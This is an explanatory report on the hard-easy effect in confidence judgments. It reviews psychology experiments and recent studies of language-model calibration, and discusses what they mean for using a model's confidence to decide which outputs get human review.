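# The hard-easy effect in AI confidence: whether it is a statistical artifact, and what it means for human review

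## What the hard-easy effect is, and how confidence decides what people review

The hard-easy effect is the tendency of people, and now language models, to overestimate their accuracy on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. Psychologists produced the best-known demonstration in the 1970s and have argued since about whether the effect reveals a fault in judgment or results from how they choose questions and score answers. The debate now matters in practice because companies use a model's confidence to decide which of its outputs a person will check.

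Suppose a company escalates a task to a human reviewer when a model's reported confidence falls below 80%, and accepts everything else unread. The model reports 90% confidence on two tasks, so both are accepted. One is a routine bug fix of a kind it has done thousands of times. The other is a frontier task, near or beyond the limit of what current models do reliably. If the model gets 97% of the routine tasks it rates at 90% right, but only 60% of the frontier ones, the company accepts 3 errors per hundred routine tasks and 40 per hundred frontier tasks at the same reported confidence.

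### Calibration and discrimination

In this report, confidence is the probability a person or model assigns to its own answer being correct. A judge is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. A single answer can't show whether a judge is calibrated, and even a long test may not. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) simulated a judge who was right 35% of the time when 20% confident and 70% of the time when 80% confident. On a 100-question test, this judge could appear perfectly calibrated as often as half the time.

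The usual summary is the overconfidence score, taken over a set of questions:

overconfidence score = mean confidence − proportion correct

Someone who averages 80% confidence and gets 60% right scores +20 points, and a negative score means underconfidence. Because the score is an average, opposite errors can cancel out. In the textbook chapter *Overconfidence*, Plous imagines a person who is 60% sure of half the answers and 100% sure of the other half, and who gets 80% right in each half. This person scores zero, even though their confidence is off by 20 points in each half.

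Discrimination, unlike calibration, depends only on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. For example, two judges, Anna and Ben, each answer ten questions and get seven right. Anna gives every answer 70%. She is calibrated, since 70% of those answers are right, but her confidence doesn't indicate which three are wrong. Ben gives each right answer 95% and each wrong one 85%. His mean confidence is 92%, so his overconfidence score is +22 points, but he ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

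Ben's numbers are far more useful for deciding what to review. Escalating every answer below 90% confidence catches all three of his errors and none of his correct answers, while any threshold applied to Anna escalates either all ten answers or none. But someone has to know Ben's habits well enough to set the threshold at 90%, because at 80% all three errors pass. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Anna scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Ben scores 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues already worried that people in calibration training would learn to do what Anna does and report their overall success rate for every answer, which makes their calibration look excellent but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

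### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence about people comes from experiments with one design. A participant sees a two-choice question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then picks an answer and states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty). The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thought their answer was less than 50% likely to be right should have picked the other one.

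Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used this design in experiments they published in 1977. Two of their tasks were nearly impossible. In one, people looked at 12 children's drawings and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. They got 53% right, and Plous gives their mean confidence as 68%. In the other, people studied market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, but their mean confidence was 65%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also asked general-knowledge questions, and split both the questions and the participants by success rate. The most knowledgeable people were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least knowledgeable were substantially overconfident on the hardest.

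The experimenters recognized that splitting one mixed test after the fact might have created the pattern. They built two separate 50-question tests, one hard and one easy, and gave them to new groups of 48 and 45 people. Calibration was essentially the same as before. This addressed their concern about the split, but not other objections that critics later raised.

Their participants did notice difficulty. Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues report a correlation of .91 between mean confidence and the percentage correct. But mean confidence ran only from 65% to 86%, while the percentage correct ran from 43% to 92%. Confidence rose with accuracy but over less than half the range, so the two had to cross somewhere in the middle. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the 1977 crossover at about 75%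 correct, with overconfidence below that point and underconfidence above it. (Plous puts the smallest gap nearer 80%.) Juslin and colleagues, severe critics of the effect, think it is not a coincidence that 75 is also the midpoint of a scale that runs from 50 to 100.

The pattern had appeared before the 1977 paper. In a hearing experiment that Clarke reported in 1960, listeners who tried to identify words through noise tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about words that were fairly clear.

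In other experiments, the participant reads a single statement instead of choosing between answers, such as "absinthe is a precious stone", and gives the probability from 0 to 100% that it is true. A participant can be as confident giving a low number as a high one. Giving 5% to a false statement, for example, is a confident judgment and a good one. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, notes that the experimenter fully controls the share of true statements, whereas the proportion correct in a choice task depends both on which questions the experimenter picked and on what the participant knows.

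A language model at work usually writes its own answer and rates that answer from 0 to 100%. On two-answer questions, a pure guesser who claims certainty is right about half the time, for an overconfidence score of about +50 points. A model writing its own answers to a frontier task may be right only 5% of the time, so its score could reach +95. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and found the hard-easy effect, with overconfidence greatest on difficult tests and underconfidence on easy ones.

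### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence into three families, based on asking the model how confident it is, using token probabilities, or measuring agreement among repeated answers.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Collecting it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the closest parallel to the confidence measured in experiments on people.

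A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each one. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes confidence as the geometric mean of these token probabilities, so that long answers do not score lower merely because they are long. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the confidence is the cube root of their product, about 0.88. This measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing can score low.

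The agreement method runs the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its output, and counts how many of the answers match the one being evaluated. If eight of ten match, confidence is 80%. The extra runs cost money, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100% confidence. A hybrid method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

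These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when reading the token probabilities. With only the bare question before the answer, the mean token score was 15%, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the mean was 73%, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers therefore made the models look underconfident under one reading and overconfident under the other. The ranking of answers by token score also changed, with average AUROC rising from .57 to .76, while the AUROC for the models' stated confidence stayed at .70. Calling a model overconfident is therefore incomplete without specifying how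 its confidence was measured.

No method is clearly best on hard questions either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) in GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. On 50 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, agreement tracked correctness best, with a rank correlation of .31 against .21 and .19 for the other two, but 50 questions are too few to separate figures that close. On 50 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model was nearly always wrong. It gave a readable confidence on only three of them, averaging 92%. Three replies are too few to establish much, but they resemble the frontier task that went through unread at 90%.

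### From a number to a review

Wherever the confidence estimate comes from, the system then compares it with a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes a version in which the model produces an answer, estimates its chance of being correct, and escalates if the estimate falls below a cut-off that depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a review. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A small statistical model combines token probabilities, stated confidence and other signals into one estimate that the language model's verdict is right. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the verdict stands; otherwise the case goes to a human moderator. They tried cut-offs between 35% and 70% on data set aside for this purpose, and the one with the lowest cost was consistently near 50%.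 *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes a similar commercial service for office work, in which Microsoft's software attaches a confidence score to each field it extracts from a document to help teams prioritize human review.

A threshold rule can accept a wrong answer or escalate a right one, and miscalibration affects which error is more common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the cut-off is 80% and the model is overconfident by 25 points, the rule accepts any answer with at least a 55% chance of being right. If the model is underconfident by 5 points, the rule requires an 85% chance. Under the hard-easy effect, the same system is overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, so a single threshold is most lenient on hard tasks, where errors are most common, and strictest on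 easy ones, where review finds the fewest errors.

Comparing average confidence with average accuracy will not reveal this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's confidence in its own decisions from how often it escalated them. Its confidence averaged 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, so it looks extremely well calibrated overall. Across conditions, however, the gaps ranged from 38 points of underconfidence in a loan-approval task to 27 points of overconfidence in a task of spotting toxic comments. These gaps do not necessarily follow difficulty, but an operator who looked only at the overall figure would have missed them.

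A model can show a hard-easy effect even if its confidence never changes. A model that attached 90% to every answer would have an overconfidence score of +30 on tasks it gets right 60% of the time and −7 on tasks it gets right 97% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about comparing models in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. If two models give identical confidence to every answer and both are overconfident, the more accurate one gets the better calibration score.

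### What "artifact" can mean

Critics of the hard-easy effect often call it an artifact, which can mean three different things. The first is that no miscalibration exists beyond chance. Merkle shows that even a judge whose every confidence is exactly right will tend to look overconfident on tests where it was unlucky and underconfident on tests where it was lucky, and the unlucky tests get classed as hard. In that case there is nothing to correct. The second is that miscalibration exists on the questions asked but comes from how they were chosen. A set heavy with trick questions makes a sensible judge look overconfident, while a random draw from the same domain would not. Anyone who escalates frontier tasks then has to ask which kind of set those tasks resemble. The third is that miscalibration exists even on fairly drawn questions but isn't a fault of reasoning, because random error or a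 loose link between confidence and accuracy is enough to produce it. Juslin and colleagues allow that something "more genuine" is present when confidence exceeds accuracy on low-accuracy sets in test after test, though they doubt that a bias in thinking explains it. A reviewer has less reason to care whether reasoning is at fault, since the 40 wrong answers per hundred given at 90% confidence get through either way.

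## The view that judges are insensitive to difficulty

Psychologists who attribute the hard-easy effect to faulty reasoning start from early experiments in which confidence rose less than half as much as accuracy did. They have proposed several explanations. These place the mistake at different points in the judgment, but all imply that confidence will change less than accuracy when difficulty changes.

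### Strength and weight of evidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published an influential account in 1992. An early version is in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force. Griffin and Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. They argue that people form an impression from the strength and then adjust too little for the weight. Readers are therefore too confident after a glowing letter from someone who barely knows the candidate, and not confident enough after a mildly positive letter from a longtime supervisor.

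They tested this with coins, because probability theory supplies the right answer. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw records of past spins and gave the probability that the coin favored heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate set of answers. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simple here. The odds start even, each head multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5:

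odds that the coin favors heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Three heads and no tails give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails also differ by three, so the probability is again 77%. The students' median confidence was 85% for the first record and 59.5% for the second. They gave too little weight to the larger sample, since three out of three looks like strong evidence and ten out of seventeen looks like almost none.

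Here are seven of the twelve records, grouped by the share of heads:

| Heads–tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 100% | 77% | 85% | +8 |
| 5–0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% | +4 |
| 2–1 | 67% | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| 6–3 | 67% | 77% | 67% | −10 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 10–7 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% | −18 |
| 19–14 | 58% | 88% | 60% | −28 |

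The correct probability is how often someone who always answers "heads" will be right, so a lower figure in that column means a harder problem. In the last three rows, the problems go from hard to easy, but the share of heads hardly changes and confidence stays at 60%. The two records with 67% heads show a small hard-easy effect, with slight overconfidence on the harder one and underconfidence on the easier one. Tversky estimated that strength influenced the students nearly six times as much as sample size did, on a scale where Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence.

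The underconfidence in these results is better established than the overconfidence. Benjamin's *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* reviews experiments of this type and finds that people usually infer too little from a sample, even one of three or five. It also describes a replication by Antoniou and colleagues with more complete financial incentives. The replication reproduced the original results, but after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, people inferred too little at every sample size. Experiments consistently find that people respond too weakly to sample size. This is enough to make the overconfidence score fall as problems get easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is above zero on the hard ones.

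People also give too little weight to base rates, or how common something is before they look at the particular case. In another of the coin experiments, 40 students learned the odds that a type of coin favored heads and then saw ten spins. When the odds were 9 to 1 against and seven spins came up heads, the median estimate of the probability that the coin favored heads was 60%, but the correct answer was 36%. The median was also 60% when the odds were 9 to 1 in favor and the spins split evenly, although the correct answer was then 90%. The success rate for a class of tasks is also a base rate, so a judge who looks only at the task at hand will tend to be overconfident in classes where success is rare.

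Strength and weight are harder to separate outside coin problems, but Tversky describes one experiment that comes close. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted their own moves and the stranger's in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or exploit the other. They were about equally confident in both sets of predictions (84% for themselves and 83% for the stranger), but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% of the time about the stranger. Griffin and Tversky think the conversation gave the students a strong impression based on little evidence.

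*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), the final report on the same project, extends the account to general-knowledge questions. Tversky proposes that people base their confidence on the balance of arguments for and against each answer, with too little regard for how much those arguments are worth, and that this explains why overconfidence depends on difficulty. The extension is less precise than the coin experiments. As Benjamin notes, the theory makes predictions only after someone has specified what counts as strength and what as weight, and there is no formula for either in a question about Finland and Zambia.

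### Neglecting the other answer

One of Griffin and Tversky's coin experiments produced a much clearer hard-easy effect. Fifty students saw the results of 12 spins and judged which of two types of coin had produced them. In the hard version, one type landed heads 60% of the time and the other 50%, so the two were difficult to tell apart. In the easy version, the rates were 60% and 25%. After nine heads, the probability that the coin was the 60% type was 72% in the hard version and 99.8% in the easy one. The students' median answers were 75% in the hard version and 80% in the easy one.

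The students saw samples with seven, eight, nine and ten heads in both versions. Averaged over these samples, the correct probability rises from 68% in the hard version to 98% in the easy one, while median confidence rises only from 70% to 76%. The students were therefore overconfident by about 3 points on the hard problems and underconfident by about 22 points on the easy ones. Tversky and Griffin's explanation is that the students judged how well the spins fitted the 60% coin and paid little attention to how well they fitted the other one.

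McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, worked out how this kind of neglect affects confidence. Suppose someone has to say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and "liqueur" seems 80% likely when considered alone. If "precious stone" also seems 80% likely on its own, the two are equally plausible and the right confidence is 50%. If "precious stone" seems only 5% likely, the right confidence is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. A person who ignores the alternative says 80% both times, which is 30 points too high in the hard case and 14 points too low in the easy one.

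In McKenzie's simulation of every combination of two standalone probabilities from 1% to 99%, these errors produced overconfidence on average. A judge who took full account of the alternative was calibrated. One who ignored it had a mean confidence of 75% and an expected accuracy of 63%, for an overconfidence score of +12 points, and one who gave it partial weight scored +4. This happens because a person who reports 70% for one answer is in effect assuming the other deserves 30%, while the other answer's standalone probability averages 50% in the simulation.

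McKenzie then reanalyzed two experiments in which people learned to make simulated medical diagnoses. One group took the alternative diagnosis into account and the other underweighted it. In the second experiment, some questions encouraged people to consider the alternative. These questions lowered the overconfidence score from 21 to 14 points in the group that had underweighted it, but made no significant difference in the other group. Neglecting the alternative can't be the whole explanation, because the group that took it into account was still overconfident by 13 to 16 points.

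In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) tested a related idea on general-knowledge questions. They propose that people first notice which answer feels more familiar, then search memory for facts about it and build an explanation of why it is right. If the explanation is acceptable, they choose that answer and base their confidence on how good the explanation seems. The less familiar answer gets little attention unless this process fails. Someone choosing between Stratford-on-Avon and London as Shakespeare's birthplace may build a good case for one and never ask whether there is a case for the other.

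To break this habit, Sieck and colleagues changed how people reported confidence. After choosing an answer, participants saw the question again with only one of the options, imagined it was the only one they had seen, and gave a probability from 0 to 100% that it was true. They did the same for the other option, and the researchers combined the two numbers. In two experiments, this lowered both confidence and overconfidence compared with the standard method. Two rival models had predicted no difference, because in these models a person's confidence already reflects both options.

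Option fixation can also make people less sensitive to difficulty. A more plausible wrong answer makes a question harder, but it won't lower the confidence of someone who never examines it. Sieck and colleagues therefore predict that the wrong answer's plausibility will affect confidence more when people rate each option separately.

Earlier attempts to change people's thinking had mixed results. In 1980 Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to write reasons for and against each answer before giving their confidence, and found less overconfidence than in a control group. But as Sieck and colleagues acknowledge, later researchers had trouble replicating the result.

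### Fixed cut-offs on a feeling of certainty

Ferrell and McGoey proposed a different mechanism in 1980, and Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell defended a version of it in 1996. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates how clear a signal is from how strong it must be before an observer reports it. On each question, a judge has a feeling of certainty. To report a number, the judge divides the range of feelings into categories and assigns a percentage to each. When the questions get harder or easier, the judge keeps the same boundaries between categories, so the hard-easy effect can arise without the judge misreading the evidence.

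A judge with two categories is enough to show what follows. Let the evidence on each question be a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, positive when it points to the right answer and negative when it points to the wrong one. Easier questions have a higher mean. The judge picks the answer the evidence points to, and feels sure if the number is more than 1 away from zero in either direction. On questions of medium difficulty, where the judge is right 75% of the time, "sure" answers turn out to be right 89% of the time and the others 65%. A judge who reports those two numbers is calibrated on medium questions. If the judge keeps the same cut and the same two numbers on other questions, the results are:

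| Questions | Accuracy | Share of answers rated 89% | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 33% | 73% | +13 |
| Medium | 75% | 42% | 75% | 0 |
| Easy | 90% | 62% | 80% | −10 |

This judge responds to difficulty by being sure less often on the hard questions. But that lowers its mean confidence by only 2 points from the medium questions, while accuracy falls by 15 points. Answers rated 89% are right 68% of the time on the hard questions and 98% of the time on the easy ones. Within each set, "sure" answers are still right more often than the others, so the judge's confidence still discriminates between right and wrong answers.

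In McKenzie's summary of the signal-detection explanation, judges cannot adjust their confidence cutoffs without feedback. The remedy would therefore differ from the one for option fixation. Asking these judges to think harder about the alternative may do nothing, but telling them how often the answers they gave 89% confidence were right on hard questions would let them change that number.

### Were the well-calibrated tests too easy?

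In the early 1990s, critics began to argue that people looked overconfident because experimenters had picked misleading questions. Several studies found that overconfidence shrank or disappeared on representative questions, drawn at random from a defined domain. Griffin and Tversky objected that these sets were also easier. If the overconfidence score falls as accuracy rises and crosses zero near 75% correct, then people will look calibrated on a set they get about 75% right, however the experimenter chose the questions.

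Settling this required questions that were both randomly drawn and hard. Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked people to compare randomly drawn pairs of US states. People were right about two-thirds of the time about which state had the larger population, but only about half the time about which had the higher voting rate or the higher level of education. Since the confidence scale starts at 50%, people who are right half the time will appear overconfident unless they rate nearly every answer as a guess. Sieck and colleagues cite the paper as showing that the choice of questions can't fully explain overconfidence.

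Other researchers followed with harder sets of questions and also found overconfidence. In *Confidence in judgment*, Harvey (1997) was convinced by the evidence that some overconfidence remains when experimenters use representative questions, though Harvey thought no single theory explained everything that affects confidence.

Juslin and colleagues were unimpressed by the new studies, arguing that showing overconfidence on difficult questions essentially repeats the hard-easy effect and so can't establish its cause. They have a point, because although the states experiment shows that random selection of pairs doesn't guarantee calibration, Griffin and Tversky still chose the topics, and people knew almost nothing about two of the three. The "too easy" objection also leaves open whether selected and representative questions would differ at the same level of difficulty, and Juslin and colleagues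 later compared sets matched for difficulty.

### Predictions that separate this view from an artifact

Luck on a finite test cannot explain the whole effect, because the effect also appears where the correct probability is known. In the coin experiments, Bayes' rule gives that probability, so nobody has to estimate accuracy from a few right and wrong answers, yet confidence still changes less than the probability does.

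Random error in the reported numbers is harder to exclude, because it can also push confidence toward the middle of the scale. But error of the same size around the same correct probability can't explain why two records that both justify 77% confidence drew median answers of 85% and 59.5%. Griffin and Tversky's account predicts this kind of difference, because it implies that people with the same level of accuracy will be more overconfident when the evidence looks more extreme.

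If people are overconfident because they neglect the other answer, making them consider it should reduce their overconfidence, as it did in studies by McKenzie and by Sieck and colleagues. If overconfidence were a scoring artifact, there would be no reason to expect this reduction unless the new procedure also changed the amount of random error, which is possible when researchers combine two ratings into one.

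Finally, the miscalibration should carry over to new questions from the same domain. The judge with fixed cut-offs will again rate a third of the answers at 89%, and about a third of those will again be wrong. If a judge had only been unlucky on one hard test, we would not expect overconfidence on the next.

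## The view that the choice of questions produces the effect

A judge can also be overconfident on one hard test after another because of how test writers choose questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991) that people judge the reliability of their own knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample of the world in which they acquired that knowledge. But test writers like questions with surprising answers. Almost everyone wrongly thinks New York is farther north than Rome, which makes it a good quiz question. Test writers are unlikely to ask whether Berlin is farther north than Rome, because most people would get it right.

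### How a cue becomes a confidence figure

The theory covers quick answers, not long deliberation. Suppose someone in West Germany has to say whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. They first try to answer from memory. A person who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 will answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. But Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate that people answer only about 19% of general-knowledge questions this way.

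When memory fails, the person thinks of a wider class that includes both cities, such as all large German cities, and looks for a cue, meaning a fact that tends to go with a large population. One cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top soccer league. This cue helps only if the person knows that one city has a team and the other doesn't. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had one, so the person would try another cue, such as whether one city is a state capital. The theory assumes that people try the most reliable cues first and stop at the first one that applies. If none applies, they guess and report 50% confidence.

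People base their confidence on the same cue they use to choose an answer. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer in the pairs where it applies. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated it for the soccer cue in West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using the 1988–89 season. When one city had a Bundesliga team and the other didn't, the city with the team was larger in 91% of pairs. Someone who has learned this pattern from experience will pick the city with the team, report 91% confidence, and be right 91% of the time across all such pairs.

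A test writer's choice of questions can break this match between confidence and accuracy. The soccer cue is wrong for about 9 of every 100 pairs it applies to. If the writer keeps all 9 exceptions and only 21 of the other pairs, the cue gives the right answer on 70% of the resulting 30 questions. Confidence is still 91%, so the overconfidence score is +21 points. If the writer leaves out the exceptions, anyone who uses the cue gets every question right and scores −9 points. The results show a hard-easy effect even though the person reasons the same way on both tests.

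Hard questions need not produce overconfidence under this theory. If the best cues in some domain are valid in only 60% of pairs, people who know the domain will report 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore predicted no hard-easy effect between two sets of questions drawn at random from familiar domains, even if one set is much harder. If people were insensitive to difficulty, the effect should appear. The prediction assumes that people's sense of how well each cue works is accurate, at least on average across a group, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call a bold assumption.

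### The city experiments

In their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. For one set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The other set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and 210 pairs from a new draw of 21 cities. This time they stressed in the instructions that X% of the answers given X% confidence should be correct.

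| Experiment | Questions | Mean confidence | Proportion correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General knowledge (selected) | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| 1 | City pairs (representative) | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 2 | General knowledge (selected) | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |
| 2 | City pairs (representative) | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |

Overconfidence almost disappeared on the city questions in both experiments. In the first, the researchers also warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a prize for the best performance. The warning made no difference. Among students who were not warned, the prize raised confidence but not accuracy.

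In the first experiment, the average error on the city questions was small because the students' underconfidence at the low end of the scale roughly canceled out their overconfidence at the high end. When they were 100% confident about a city, they were right 90.8% of the time. That is much better than the 72.4% they managed on general knowledge, but a reviewer who accepted only the answers they were certain about would still have let through about 9 errors per hundred.

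The researchers also considered whether cities were an unusual topic. From the 300 pairs, they picked 50 that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and found that the students were overconfident on these too. They concluded that the selection of questions causes the overconfidence, whatever the topic. But the result fits the rival view equally well, because if difficulty itself causes overconfidence, the students should also be overconfident on hard city pairs. The result does show that good average calibration on a representative set doesn't guarantee good calibration on its hardest questions.

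Gigerenzer and colleagues found better evidence against the idea that people are insensitive to difficulty in two earlier experiments by other researchers. In 1987 Ronis and Yates had people predict the results of basketball games and answer general-knowledge questions. The predictions were harder, but people were more overconfident about the general-knowledge questions, which reverses the usual effect. Because the games hadn't been played yet, experimenters couldn't pick them for their surprising results, as they can with quiz questions. In a 1988 experiment by Keren, people identified letters that appeared briefly on a screen. They got 63.5% right with short exposures and 77.2% with long ones, and their overconfidence score didn't differ significantly from zero in either case. Gigerenzer and colleagues were reinterpreting these results, not running new tests of their theory, and they acknowledge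 that it can't explain the considerable underconfidence on another of Keren's visual tasks.

### Do test writers favor misleading questions?

The theory requires test writers to choose misleading questions more often than they would by chance. Juslin tested this in 1994 by asking people to choose questions that would test someone's knowledge. Koriat (2017) recounts in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items* that the chosen questions produced strong overconfidence, while questions drawn at random from the same domain produced none. Developers who build an AI benchmark by keeping the questions that current models get wrong may be doing something similar.

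Koriat studied whether test takers, like test writers, can spot misleading questions. Twenty students judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat warned them that most people had been wrong about some of the pairs and asked them to identify those pairs. They flagged 53% of the misleading pairs and 51% of the others, no better than chance. People did no better with general-knowledge questions unless Koriat told them the correct answers. This may explain how test writers recognize such questions, since they know the answer and can notice when it differs from the one they would have given.

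Misleading questions also damage discrimination. Koriat reviews several studies in which people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones on questions that most people got wrong. On a test made up mainly of such questions, lowering everyone's confidence by 20 points would improve the overconfidence score, but confidence would still be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

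### Confidence in each answer and estimates of the total

After every 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the students how many of the 50 they had answered correctly. The results from the first experiment, converted to answers out of 50, are roughly as follows:

| Questions | Number correct implied by mean confidence | Students' own estimate | Actual number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33 | 25 | 26 |
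| City pairs | 35 | 27 | 36 |

The students were overconfident in their individual general-knowledge answers but estimated their total almost perfectly. On the city questions, their confidence was well calibrated, but they underestimated their total by 9.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this with a story in which one friend serves another a wine and asks where the grapes grew. The taster knows the cues and is fairly confident about each wine, but also knows that the host sometimes picks an untypical bottle, so expects to get fewer right overall than that confidence suggests. If the host secretly starts picking bottles at random, the taster will do better than expected. Similarly, students judge each answer by what they know about cities, but estimate their total by how they usually do on quizzes, which tend to contain tricky questions.

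The second experiment supports the idea that people treat the two judgments differently. Of the 97 students, 67 estimated that fewer than 100% of the answers they had rated at 100% were correct. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, most of these students said they had been certain of each answer but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which.

The researchers also varied how often the students estimated how many answers they had right. On general knowledge, mean confidence was 18.9 points above the estimated percentage correct when students estimated after every 50 questions, but only 6.9 points above it when they estimated after every two. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that after two questions, people can still remember how confident they were and use that as a guide.

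They also take the accurate estimates of total correct answers as evidence that people notice how difficult questions are. The first experiment gives this only weak support. Students estimated that they got about 25 right on general knowledge and 27 on cities, but they actually got 9 more right on cities. Their general knowledge estimate may have been accurate mostly because they expect to get about half of any quiz right. The second experiment gives stronger support. Among students who estimated after every 50 questions, estimates were 52.0% for general knowledge and 63.5% for cities, while accuracy was 56.8% and 74.5%.

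Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, accept that people's confidence in single answers usually differs from their estimate of how many answers they got right in total, but they follow Griffin and Tversky in explaining the gap differently. They say people base the estimated total on the general difficulty of the task and on past results, not on the arguments for and against each answer. If people had to base both judgments on the same evidence, the gap should disappear.

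To test this, they gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles, such as "introvert, analytic, decisive", and had them predict how people with each profile had answered 78 questions about their habits and preferences. Half of the students predicted the answers of one randomly chosen person and stated their confidence. The others estimated what percentage of people with the profile had given each answer. The two groups gave almost the same numbers, which averaged 72.1%, but accuracy was only 59.6%. Asking about percentages instead of single cases therefore doesn't by itself remove overconfidence. However, Gigerenzer and colleagues studied people's estimates of their own scores, which none of these students gave.

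The experiment also provides some evidence of faulty reasoning. Another group of students, who saw no profiles, estimated how common each answer was among their peers. Their estimates matched the real answers better than the first group's predictions did, so the first group would have done better by ignoring the profiles and relying on what students generally know about one another. This resembles the neglect of base rates in the coin experiments. But Brenner and colleagues chose the 78 questions, and that choice may account for some of the overconfidence.

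### Comparing selected and representative questions at the same difficulty

The city experiments were open to Griffin and Tversky's "too easy" objection, and two sets of questions were not enough to settle it. By 1998 there were enough studies for a better comparison, and Juslin and colleagues collected 95 selected samples of questions and 35 representative ones. All the questions tested general knowledge in the standard two-choice design.

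Mean confidence was 73% for both selected and representative samples of questions. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the representative ones, so the overconfidence scores were +9 and +1 points. We would expect this if people rely on the same cues in both cases and the cues fail more often on selected questions. The low score for representative questions is not mainly a result of positive and negative scores cancelling out, because the mean absolute score was also low, at 3 points for representative samples compared with 10 for selected ones.

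Juslin and colleagues then looked only at hard samples, where people got less than 70% right. They matched each representative sample with the selected samples that had the same proportion correct. This left 12 representative and 29 selected samples, both with a mean accuracy of 65%. The overconfidence score was +5 points for the representative samples and +10 for the selected ones. This difference is some evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence beyond the effect of difficulty. Brenner and colleagues had written in 1996 that they knew of no such evidence.

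The comparison between selected and representative questions only partly answers the "too easy" objection, because half of the overconfidence remains on representative questions. It also draws on different studies, which may differ in more than how the experimenters chose the questions. For example, Juslin's laboratory collected 17 of the 35 representative samples, and Swedish participants were more common in the representative samples than in the selected ones. Juslin and colleagues found the difference between selected and representative questions among both Swedish and non-Swedish participants, so nationality doesn't explain it, but the topics or procedures might. Juslin's 1994 experiment with people who picked test questions is stronger evidence about the effect of selection, because it compared the two methods within a single study.

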